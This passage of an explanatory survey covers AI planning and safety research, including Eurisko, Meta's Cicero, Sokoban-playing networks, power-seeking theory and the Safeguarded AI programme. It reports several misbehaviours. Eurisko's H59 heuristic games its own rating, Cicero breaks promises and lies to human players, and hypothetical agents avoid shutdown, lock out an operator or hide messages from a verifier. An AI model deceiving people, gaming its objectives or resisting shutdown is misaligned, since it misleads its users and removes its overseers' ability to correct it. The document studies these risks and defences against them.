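Eurisko became famous for winning the 1981 national tournament of the wargame Traveller, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. Each player had a budget of a trillion credits to design a fleet, under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat entered the rules as 146 units and let the program simulate battles between fleets. Most players brought about 20 large ships with one huge weapon each. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. After the organisers changed the rules, Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

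Much of Eurisko's success came from loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 people to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough. The fleet also included a tiny ship that normal enemy ships could not hit. If Eurisko had been losing, every other ship could have withdrawn for repairs while this one stayed in the battle line, and the battle would then have started again.

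H59 similarly exploited its evaluation by meeting the written criterion in a way its author had not foreseen. Lenat objected to H59 but welcomed the strange fleet because he wanted to win the tournament. He also warned that little of what Eurisko had found would apply to real ships. A navy that used the game's rules to model combat would have bought many ships with features, such as two spare sailors, that helped in the game but probably not in real combat.

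Lenat contributed to Eurisko's victory. The program ran for about 1,300 hours, and roughly every 12 hours of running time he went through the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid, and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won without the other.

### What outsiders could check

Other researchers had trouble assessing such claims. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, criticised the techniques of Eurisko's predecessor as "somewhat obscure". At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kenneth Haase wrote a new program based on Eurisko, which he called controversial. Lenat had hoped that heuristics for improving heuristics would keep Eurisko's new concepts usable for further discoveries. Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, concluded that this seemed to have failed, and that more general rules had taken over the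 job. But he thought a blanket condemnation was unfair, because a discovery program still needs some way to revise its own search. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, acknowledged that learning new heuristics was much harder than they had expected.

Lenat kept Eurisko's source code to himself and later said he had no copy. In late 2023, after his death, enthusiasts found it among his files in an archive of old Stanford computers, as White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives*. Another enthusiast soon ran it "with almost no changes", and seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for running it.

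The log confirms that Eurisko's heuristics rewrote heuristics and that the program tracked credit. The story of H59 still rests on Lenat's account. People can now run the program and look for similar rules, but a new run might not produce H59 again.

### Cicero's objective

Cicero's goal was harder to tamper with, because its planner could not edit the formula it maximised. Meta built Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Before each turn, the players negotiate in private, then secretly submit moves that all take effect at once. Promises are not binding, but players need allies to do well.

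Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) describe the system in *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning*. It works roughly as follows:

1. A network predicts each player's likely moves from the board and the conversation so far.
2. A planning module uses these predictions to choose the moves Cicero intends to make, and moves it would like its partner to make.
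3. A language model writes a message to the partner, conditioned on those moves.
4. Filters discard messages that make no sense, do not fit the intended moves, or would harm Cicero's position.
5. When new messages arrive, the planner runs again. Cicero submits its moves when the negotiation ends.

The planner assumes that each player i wants to maximise

U = u(π) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here π stands for all the players' policies, and πᵢ for the policy of player i. The first term, u(π), is player i's expected score. The policy τᵢ is a prediction of how a human would play in the same position, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far πᵢ is from τᵢ. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

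A program that learns Diplomacy only by playing against itself may develop conventions that people do not share, and then it cannot cooperate with them. The penalty keeps Cicero's play close to human play, which makes its moves easier for allies to understand and its predictions of their moves more realistic.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, against 82 different people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Seven equal players would average 14.3%. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

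### Promises that Cicero broke

Meta's team said it built Cicero to be largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. The language model's messages were supposed to reflect the moves the planner had chosen. Peter Park and colleagues dispute this description in their survey *AI Deception* (2023; journal version 2024). They examined records of Cicero's games and found many examples of deception that Meta's paper had not reported.

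In one game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite having a non-aggression agreement with the human who played Russia. In another, it played France and agreed with Germany to attack England in the North Sea. It then offered to help England defend the North Sea against an invasion. Cicero won this game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

Cicero also told a lie that had nothing to do with its moves. After a technical failure kept it offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This lie came from training the language model on human players' messages, not from the planner.

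Park and colleagues picked out striking cases, which show that Cicero could deceive but not how often it did. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) is more systematic. The researchers organised 24 new games with people and translated the messages into a structured form to compare what players said with what they did. They found Cicero relatively cooperative and concluded that it had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Cicero did break promises, but deception does not seem to have been the main source of its strength.

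Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but each game had only two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining places. If all seven players had been equally good, a copy of Cicero would still have won between 43% and 71% of the games. The researchers had told the human players that a computer was taking part, and the players could usually identify it. In Meta's league, nobody knew during play that they were playing with a computer, which probably made Cicero's story about a girlfriend more believable.

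### From an honest message to a betrayal

A program can state its intentions honestly every time and still betray its allies. Suppose Cicero plays France and is deciding whether to move a fleet into the English Channel, which would threaten England. For one definite move, the penalty in the formula is −λ log τ, where τ is now the probability that a human would make that move. With invented numbers and λ = 0.02, the planner calculates:

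| Moment | Move | Expected score | Probability for a human | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Germany's offer | stay out | 0.20 | 90% | 0.198 |
| Before Germany's offer | enter | 0.22 | 10% | 0.174 |
| After Germany's offer | stay out | 0.20 | 90% | 0.198 |
| After Germany's offer | enter | 0.30 | 10% | 0.254 |

Cicero's planner first selects a plan to stay out of the Channel, so the language model writes to England, "I'll stay out." Germany then offers to support an attack, which makes entering more valuable. When the planner runs again, it chooses to enter, and England loses its territory even though the message was true when Cicero sent it.

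The formula contains no term for keeping promises. A promise affects the result only indirectly, because the network that predicts human play also takes the conversation as input. If people usually do what they have promised, the prediction shifts towards staying out. But experienced Diplomacy players sometimes break their word, and the penalty does not discourage a betrayal that a human might also commit. If λ were 0.1, Cicero would keep its promise in this example, with 0.189 for staying out against 0.070 for entering. It would also give up other good moves because people rarely make them.

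As Park and colleagues point out, replanning could explain the attack on Russia but not the offer to England, because Cicero had already agreed with Germany to attack England when it made the offer. However, the offer was conditional, and the planner's intentions covered only moves for the current turn. They did not settle what Cicero would do if somebody invaded, so the language model may have been free to write something reassuring. The filters compared messages with the intended moves and could easily miss a promise about a hypothetical situation.

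### The robot and the vase

Leaving something out of a formula or a model can cause harm without any negotiation or self-modification. Suppose a household robot has to get from the hall to the kitchen. It can go through a narrow corridor, which takes two moves, or through the study and the living room, which takes three. The action model has one action:

- **move(x, y).** Preconditions: at(x), connected(x, y). Add: at(y). Delete: at(x).

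An optimal planner routes a robot through a corridor, where the robot knocks over a vase. The planner's model contains no fact about the vase, so the plan is correct by that model, and a plan checker would accept it.

An engineer adds the fact intact(vase) to the model and specifies that moving into the corridor deletes it. The model now correctly predicts that the vase will break, but the planner still returns the same plan because its goal is only at(kitchen) and the corridor route takes two moves instead of three. The engineer has to add intact(vase) to the goal as well. If somebody then leaves a laptop on the study floor, she has to make the same changes to the model and the goal to protect the laptop.

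Since nobody can list every object worth protecting, some researchers have looked for a general penalty on side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) propose one in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. Their agent also estimates how well it could achieve a set of other, auxiliary goals. Leaving out a scaling factor, the penalty for action a in state s is

λ Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

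where Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could still achieve auxiliary goal i after taking the action, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is how well it could do so after doing nothing.

Suppose one auxiliary goal is to bring someone the vase. Its value is 0.8 while the vase is intact and 0 once it is broken, and the extra move through the other rooms reduces the robot's reward by 0.1. If λ is 1, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.8, so the robot takes the longer route. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.08, so the robot goes through the corridor. A very large λ might stop the robot from doing anything useful. The penalty also applies to actions that make an auxiliary goal easier, which discourages the agent from gaining more control than its task requires.

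Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, a crate blocked the way to the goal. An ordinary agent pushed it irreversibly into a corner. The agent with the penalty took a longer route and left the crate movable, even though the researchers had generated its auxiliary goals at random. In a follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a single random auxiliary goal in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, though not all, but performed somewhat worse.

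Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues applied a related idea to symbolic planning in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022). They look for plans that interfere as little as possible with what other agents in the same environment can do. They translate this into an ordinary planning problem with costs, which existing optimal planners can solve. Their method would protect the vase if the model contained both the vase and someone who might want to use it. If the model leaves the vase out, the planner can't represent breaking it, so the plan incurs no penalty for doing so.

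### Locating the fault

After the accident, an engineer can search the robot's action model for the word "vase" and see within seconds why the planner ignored it. Lenat's group needed longer, but they traced H59's rating to a single slot. With Cicero, a record of the planner's scores would show which message made an attack more valuable than keeping a promise, but not why the language model wrote the offer to England. Cicero did give the Russian player a reason for the attack, but the language model wrote that reason, and nothing guaranteed that it matched the planner's calculation.

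In all three cases, people located the problem by observing the behaviour. To prevent it, they would have had to notice beforehand that something was missing: a fact about the vase, protection for the list of discoverers, or a term for broken promises. Each omission is obvious once someone has pointed it out, but a file can be readable without showing what its author forgot to include.

Even a known omission can be hard to repair. Meta could have subtracted points for every move that breaks a promise, but the planner would first need a list of Cicero's promises, which exist only as ordinary sentences. A program that extracts commitments from messages, like the translation step in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, could produce that list. But the program would sometimes extract the wrong commitments, and the planner would then keep promises that Cicero had never made and break others without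 any penalty.

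## Sokoban agents: planning that a network learned without being built to plan

An engineer could find out why the household robot broke the vase by reading its action model. A network that learns only from reward has no explicit action model to read, and its developers may not know whether it plans. Researchers have studied this question most closely in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

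### The puzzle and the network

In the version researchers use, the player moves around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Solving Sokoban puzzles is PSPACE-complete in general, like STRIPS planning.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play from images of the board. It earned 10 points for finishing a puzzle and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for each step. They gave it no rules of movement, no search algorithm and no solved examples. The network has three layers, each of which keeps a set of numbers for every square of the board and carries them over from one move to the next. The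 network runs all three layers three times before each move.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new puzzles from the easiest set. Two networks with planning built into their structure solved 84% and 56%. But an ordinary deep network without memory solved 96%, so a high score alone does not show that a network plans.

Guez and colleagues also held the player still for up to ten steps at the start, so that the network could process the same board repeatedly. This improved its results on medium-difficulty puzzles by about 5%. Extra time helps a planner but would not help a system with a fixed set of reactions. They deliberately defined planning by such behaviour and left open what happened inside the network.

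### Reading the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter test for planning. A network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

They used probes to look for plans in a network of the same design. A probe is a very simple classifier that predicts something from some of a network's internal numbers. One probe used the 32 numbers that a layer stored for a square to predict in which direction, if any, the player would next push a box off that square. Another predicted from which direction the player would next step onto it. Similar probes given only the board did much worse, so the network itself must have computed most of this information.

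Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. In one puzzle, the routes of two boxes first led to the same target. One of these boxes could reach only that target, and after a few more rounds of computation the other box's route led elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall partway through a game, the planned route changed to avoid it.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate such probes are on difficult puzzles. Their probe for boxes had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100, and the one for the player had 72.3. The F1 score falls when a probe misses moves and when it predicts moves that never happen. The probe for boxes predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance.

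These measurements help explain why extra time is useful. At the start of a puzzle, the plan is short and often wrong, and it becomes longer and more accurate with each round of computation. In the puzzles that the network solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

The network also learned to gain time for planning, though nobody had programmed this tactic or rewarded it directly. Early in a puzzle, it often walks the player in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its plans were worse at the start of these circles than at comparable moments (an F1 score of 51 versus 68) and improved faster during the circles. Giving it six steps without penalty at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. Researchers also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller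 penalty, and these stood still in place of many of the circling steps.

### Changing the plan

A probe can pick up information that a network stores but does not use. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues changed the stored numbers and observed what the network did. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 puzzles that tested the player's route and 200 that tested a box's. The network normally takes the short route, so they changed the stored numbers to indicate that the squares on that route would never be used and that the next move led onto the long one. They counted the change as a success if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

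| Layer changed | Player takes long route | Same, with random changes | Box takes long route | Same, with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes were similar in size, and their success varied widely between trials. The targeted changes worked much more reliably, so the network uses these numbers to choose its moves.

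These puzzles were simple and specially made. On difficult standard puzzles, Taufeeque and colleagues redirected a box in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if success in any one of three alternative directions counted. Changing the prediction for the player worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count. When they stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

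### How routes grow and disappear

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. In 59 of them, the numbers represent routes. For example, a high number in a "right" channel may mean that the player will push a box right from that square. The weights that connect these channels show how a plan forms:

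1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets, and start short pieces of route next to them.
2. Other weights extend the pieces square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it cannot continue.
3. Walls produce negative numbers. If a route runs into a wall, these numbers spread back along the route and erase it.
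4. If two routes lead in different directions from the same square, the one with the higher number suppresses the other.

In one puzzle, a route growing backwards from a target went up at a junction and reached a dead end. The negative numbers spread back to the junction, and the network switched to the other branch. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad branch and planned a route through the wall.

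They also tested whether the 59 route channels matter for solving puzzles. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen route channels. Four more networks they trained separately developed similar channels and connections.

In the 2024 study, the researchers could not find a value for each plan, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not compare alternative plans. According to the later study, the numbers that mark a route also serve as a rough value. This is consistent with the earlier failure to find one, although it stretches the usual meaning of "value".

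The explanation is incomplete. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they do not know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. But the researchers understood enough to fix one weakness. On large boards the numbers faded before the two ends of a route met, and the network failed on zigzag mazes larger than 15 by 15 squares. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve mazes up to 25 by 25.

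### Chess moves and rhymes

A chess network provides similar but narrower evidence. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined Leela Chess Zero's network without its tree search. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Bush and colleagues point out that this study found look-ahead but did not investigate a broader ability to plan.

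*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's internal activity represented "rabbit" before it had written the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model had therefore chosen a rhyme in advance and written the line to fit it. Taufeeque and colleagues note that such an explanation holds only for the prompt examined, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

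*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that Sokoban networks that carry information from one move to the next did best with four layers, while networks without this memory did best with eight and still scored lower. We would expect this if memory saves a network from rebuilding its plan before every move.

A Sokoban network has only about 1.3 million weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of attempts to work out what networks compute, describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and explaining planning or deception in the largest current models.

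### A learned planner and a written one

The blocks planner reads its goal from a file. The Sokoban network receives an image that shows where the targets are, but not that boxes belong on them. Training encoded that goal in the network's weights, including those that start routes at the targets and those that erase routes at walls.

The resulting goal differs slightly from the one the developers rewarded. Each step reduced the reward, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no stored preference for short routes in the network. The network normally chooses short routes because their two ends meet sooner. To test this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares still missing. The network chose the longer one, though someone who knew only the reward would have predicted the shorter.

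The network's goal is also much harder to replace than the blocks planner's. An engineer can make the blocks planner build a different tower by editing one line. The Sokoban network will plan for new target positions if an operator moves the targets in the image, but the developers would probably have to retrain it to make it do something else, such as keep every box at least two squares from a wall. Changing its internal numbers during play might work, but the experiments suggest that they would have to keep changing them.

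A program could partly check the network's plan before the network acts on it, by replaying the routes predicted by a probe under the rules of Sokoban, which are known exactly. However, the probe's prediction may differ from what the network goes on to do. If the probe got each push right with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it would predict an entire 30-push plan correctly only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of the time. Real errors probably cluster, which would make the figure higher, but the network can also revise its plan after the check. A shield that blocks fatal pushes as they come up would be more reliable and would not need to read the plan.

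### Learned optimisers with their own objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described how learned planning could become dangerous. Training searches for weights that earn a high reward, and it might find a network that itself searches for plans and rates them by its own objective. They called such a network a "mesa-optimizer". Its objective has to lead to good results in training, but it may differ from the developers' objective and lead to different behaviour outside training.

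Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. The researchers observed only the agent's behaviour, so the experiment did not show whether the agent searched for plans internally.

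Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about a network that understands it is in training. If its objective differs from the one it is being trained for, it might behave well until its developers can no longer change it.

Taufeeque and colleagues say their 2025 study proves that agents of this general kind exist, because the Sokoban network plans internally and has learned a way to rate routes. Whether this is right depends on how strictly we read the original definition, which requires the network to represent its objective explicitly. The network marks targets as places where routes should end, which fits the definition. But its preference for short routes exists only in how fast routes grow, which is hard to call an explicit objective.

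The evidence shows that reward alone can produce internal planning, at least in a network whose structure suits the puzzle. It also shows a small, measured difference between the reward and what the network pursues. This difference is harmless because a slightly longer route still solves the puzzle. There is no sign of deception, and we should not expect any, because the network can only push boxes around a board and has no information about its developers or training. These experiments cannot show how often larger networks develop objectives of their own.

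### Why more options are usually better

Some researchers argue that long-term planning is dangerous even if nobody has made a mistake about the objective, because many different goals are easier to achieve with more control. Turner and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

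Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the total reward an optimal agent collects from s onwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. E is the average over many possible reward functions. Power therefore measures how well an agent could do from a state if we did not yet know its goal.

Suppose an agent can either be shut down or enter a hallway with three rooms, and it stays forever in the final state it chooses. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of being shut down is 0.5, the average of one such number. The power of the hallway is 0.75, the average of the largest of three such numbers.

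The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and shutdown has the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, an agent that cares enough about the distant future will therefore avoid shutdown. The theorem generalises this. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

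The result applies whether the policy comes from a neural network, a planner or a table. It assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result to nearly optimal policies.

A result that holds for most rearrangements of the rewards also tells us little about a particular system, because developers do not choose rewards at random. If they give shutdown the highest reward, an optimal agent will choose it. Training with a reward also need not produce an agent that pursues that reward, as Turner himself argued in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". The Sokoban network is a small example, since it prefers whichever route connects first.

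Finally, the environment has to contain the relevant options, and no move in Sokoban affects an off-switch. Keeping boxes out of corners is a harmless equivalent, since it is useful for most placements of the targets.

### The proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that a sufficiently capable agent that plans for the long term has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, whether or not it was trained by reinforcement learning. They think tests are unlikely to reveal this, because good behaviour in a test where the agent cannot escape is weak evidence of how it would behave if it could, and a test that let it escape would be dangerous.

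Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. An abstract of the article also mentions mandatory reporting.

The proposal covers only "sufficiently capable" agents, so it would not apply to the Sokoban network or the Perseverance scheduler. But regulators would need a way to recognise the agents it covers. If tests cannot reveal dangerous intentions, they may also fail to reveal the full extent of an agent's abilities. The resources used to build an agent are easier to measure, but they reveal little about how far ahead it plans. *Position* (2025) suggests basing regulation on the sequences of actions that agents carry out autonomously.

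The Sokoban studies make it harder to judge from a system's design whether it plans. An inspector who searched Guez's code for a planner would have found none. A rule covering everything trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks would include this network, but also many systems that do not plan. Probes might eventually help inspectors identify which systems plan, which would weaken the claim that testing cannot work. But nobody can yet read the plans of a large model as well as those of a Sokoban network.

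A ban would also have serious drawbacks. Long-term planning is useful for much of what people want from AI agents, and if only one country enforced the ban, the work might move elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues would presumably accept these drawbacks, since they regard the alternative as a threat to human survival. How convincing the proposal is depends largely on how likely we think capable agents are to act on the incentive, and the theorem does not give a probability for any real system.

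The argument also applies to hand-written planners. Suppose a robot's action model specifies that an operator can switch the robot off and that locking a door keeps the operator out. If the robot needs more time than the operator will allow, a sound planner may return a plan that begins by locking the door. An engineer can find that step before the robot moves, and can delete the action or forbid it in the specification. With a learned planner, she would first have to discover that the network represents the door, the operator and the switch.

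## Safeguarded AI: a programme to guarantee safety with models, specifications and proofs

Nobody can read every plan that a highly capable AI system produces, so some researchers want the system to prove that its actions are safe before it takes them. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on this idea. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer better known as "davidad".

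Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They start from the limits of testing, noting that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

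The guarantee can be a probability. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), which set out the programme's original plan, gives an example of such a specification: the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000.

### Grades of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it. The grades don't measure how feasible each part is to build, and a 4 in one column is not equivalent to a 4 in another.

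| Grade | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | trained black-box simulator | human judges | informal tests |
| 2 | learned causal models, tested against models that people made | ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written, for limited properties | randomised tests |
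| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | automated search for failures |
| 5 | none, because the specification holds in every possible world | parts that an AI wrote and people audited | the same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | hand-written and comprehensive | search that would eventually cover every input |
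| 7 | | everything people might want, in all contexts | grades 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | grade 7, with a known limit on what is still uncovered |
| 9 | | | sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | grade 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees require a verifier of grade 8 or above. The random simulations of ACAS Xu would be about grade 3, and a Reluplex proof would be grade 9 if we ignore its rounding errors.

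A good verifier cannot make up for a poor world model. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why accurate predictions are not enough for a safety case. A learned model may associate poor visibility with collisions, but the case has to establish what happens to a particular vehicle when visibility gets worse. Grade 4 specifications have a similar weakness. If a network has learned to report pedestrians as red lights, a proof that uses its reports will establish the wrong property.

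### One decision on a power grid

Electricity grids were the programme's main example. Operators keep spare power stations running because they do not know exactly how close they are to a blackout. Balancing supply and demand costs Britain over £3 billion a year according to *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025), while ARIA (2024) put the cost at £7 billion for 2022/3. An AI system might balance the grid more cheaply, but it would have to respect rules such as always keeping a set number of minutes of backup power.

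Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system sells power from a battery holding 100 megawatt-hours (MWh). The specification requires at least 40 MWh to remain at all times. According to the world model, a drop in the wind can drain up to 20 MWh an hour. A simple backup controller can stop all sales and start a gas plant, but the plant takes half an hour to start, and the battery may lose another 10 MWh in that time. A program called the gatekeeper stands between the AI and the battery:

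1. The AI proposes to sell 50 MWh over the next hour. This could leave only 30 MWh, so the AI cannot prove that the sale is safe, and the gatekeeper blocks it.
2. The AI proposes 35 MWh. At least 45 MWh would remain after an hour, but if the backup controller then had to take over, the battery could fall to 35 MWh. The gatekeeper blocks this sale too.
3. The AI proposes 30 MWh and supplies a proof that at least 50 MWh will remain, and at least 40 MWh if the backup controller takes over. The gatekeeper checks the proof and allows the sale.

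The original plan describes this arrangement as one option. If the AI doesn't produce a valid proof in time, the backup controller takes over, and the previous check has already established that this is safe. The water tank's shield computed every safe action in advance, whereas the gatekeeper only checks a proof that the AI has to find.

Engineers could also verify a controller once, before they install it. For this, Dalrymple wanted to adapt some large AI models to help experts write the world model and specification, others to search for proofs, and one to serve as a controller simple enough to verify.

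### A barrier certificate

A safety proof for a controller has to cover everything that might happen for as long as the controller runs. A barrier certificate does this with a function of the system's state that is zero or negative in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and that cannot rise above zero as the system runs.

Let x be the temperature of a transformer, in degrees above the surrounding air. An AI system controls the electrical load. Ten minutes later, the temperature is

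x′ = 0.8x + u + w

The transformer keeps 80% of its extra heat, the load adds u, which is between 0 and 10 degrees, and the weather adds w, between −2 and 2 degrees. The transformer starts at 40 degrees or less, and 70 degrees would damage it. The proposed certificate is B(x) = x − 60, and a checker tests three conditions:

- At the start, x is at most 40, so B is at most −20.
- In the danger zone, x is at least 70, so B is at least 10.
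- If B(x) is at most 0, then x is at most 60. The next temperature is at most 0.8 × 60 + 10 + 2 = 60, so B is still at most 0.

The transformer therefore never reaches 70 degrees, whatever loads the AI chooses and however long it runs. Finding a suitable function is harder than checking one. For example, the function B(x) = x − 50 fails the third condition because 50 degrees can lead to 52, even though the transformer is just as safe. For systems with many variables, researchers train neural networks to propose the function.

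This certificate used no information about the AI. If the load could add up to 20 degrees, the temperature could go from 60 to 70 in one step, and the proof would fail. It would work again if someone proved that the AI never adds more than 10 degrees when x is above 45, which is feasible for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu.

Other certificates limit the probability of reaching a dangerous state. Suppose a function of the system's state is never negative, is at least 1 in every dangerous state, and never increases on average from one step to the next. If it starts at 0.001, the chance of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most 1 in 1,000.

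### Can anyone write the world model?

The transformer has one variable and a known equation, but critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can write an adequate model of the things that make advanced AI dangerous. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that screens DNA sequences and rejects those that could be used to make pathogens. Critics object that the effect of a new virus depends on the whole human body. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell was close to the limit of what scientists could do.

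Supporters reply that a model can be cautious instead of exact. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it might be enough to show that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but a false alarm is more acceptable than a missed pathogen. A simpler rule would let a DNA synthesis machine make only sequences on a list that biologists have approved.

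The approved list is a good answer because the proof then concerns only the machine, and biologists remain responsible for the biology. The protein test is less convincing because a sequence could do harm in another way, such as by producing a toxin. The critics are therefore right that nobody can currently prove a new sequence harmless, but a narrower guarantee could still prevent a good deal of harm.

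Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest including the model's unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%. Someone also has to estimate ε, because it can't be proved.

They also argue that an AI system can endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But a guarantee has to cover every route that would work, not just the one an attacker needs to understand.

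### Modelling people

People are harder to model than transformers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can list everything a person might do, rather than try to predict what the person will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case. The proofs for ACAS X treat the other pilot this way.

This works when a person's possible actions are few and physical, but not for a chatbot that might manipulate its users. If the model includes every possible reaction to a message, then even a greeting might lead to disaster, and the verifier would have to reject everything. For the verifier to approve any message, the model would have to rule out some reactions, which requires knowledge of psychology that nobody has.

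Supporters largely accept this. They see the approach as a way to use powerful AI for well-understood engineering problems, and do not recommend it for chatbots. To stop an AI from hiding messages or tricks in its solutions, they also propose requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then convey only one bit of information, by answering or declining to answer. Few practical tasks have a single correct solution, but weaker versions of this requirement only limit how much choice the AI has.

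The critics' objection therefore holds for general-purpose AI. It also reveals a tension in the case for the programme, because supporters often point to very capable general systems when arguing that it is urgent, but to electricity grids and supply chains when arguing that it is feasible.

### Harms missing from the specification

An AI system could obey the rule "never let the voltage fall below this level" by raising the voltage until it damaged equipment. A grid engineer would notice that the rule needs an upper limit too. The rule against harming people who would otherwise have been unharmed has a less obvious gap. It permits the AI to let a blackout happen that it foresees and could easily prevent, because the same people would have been harmed if the AI had done nothing.

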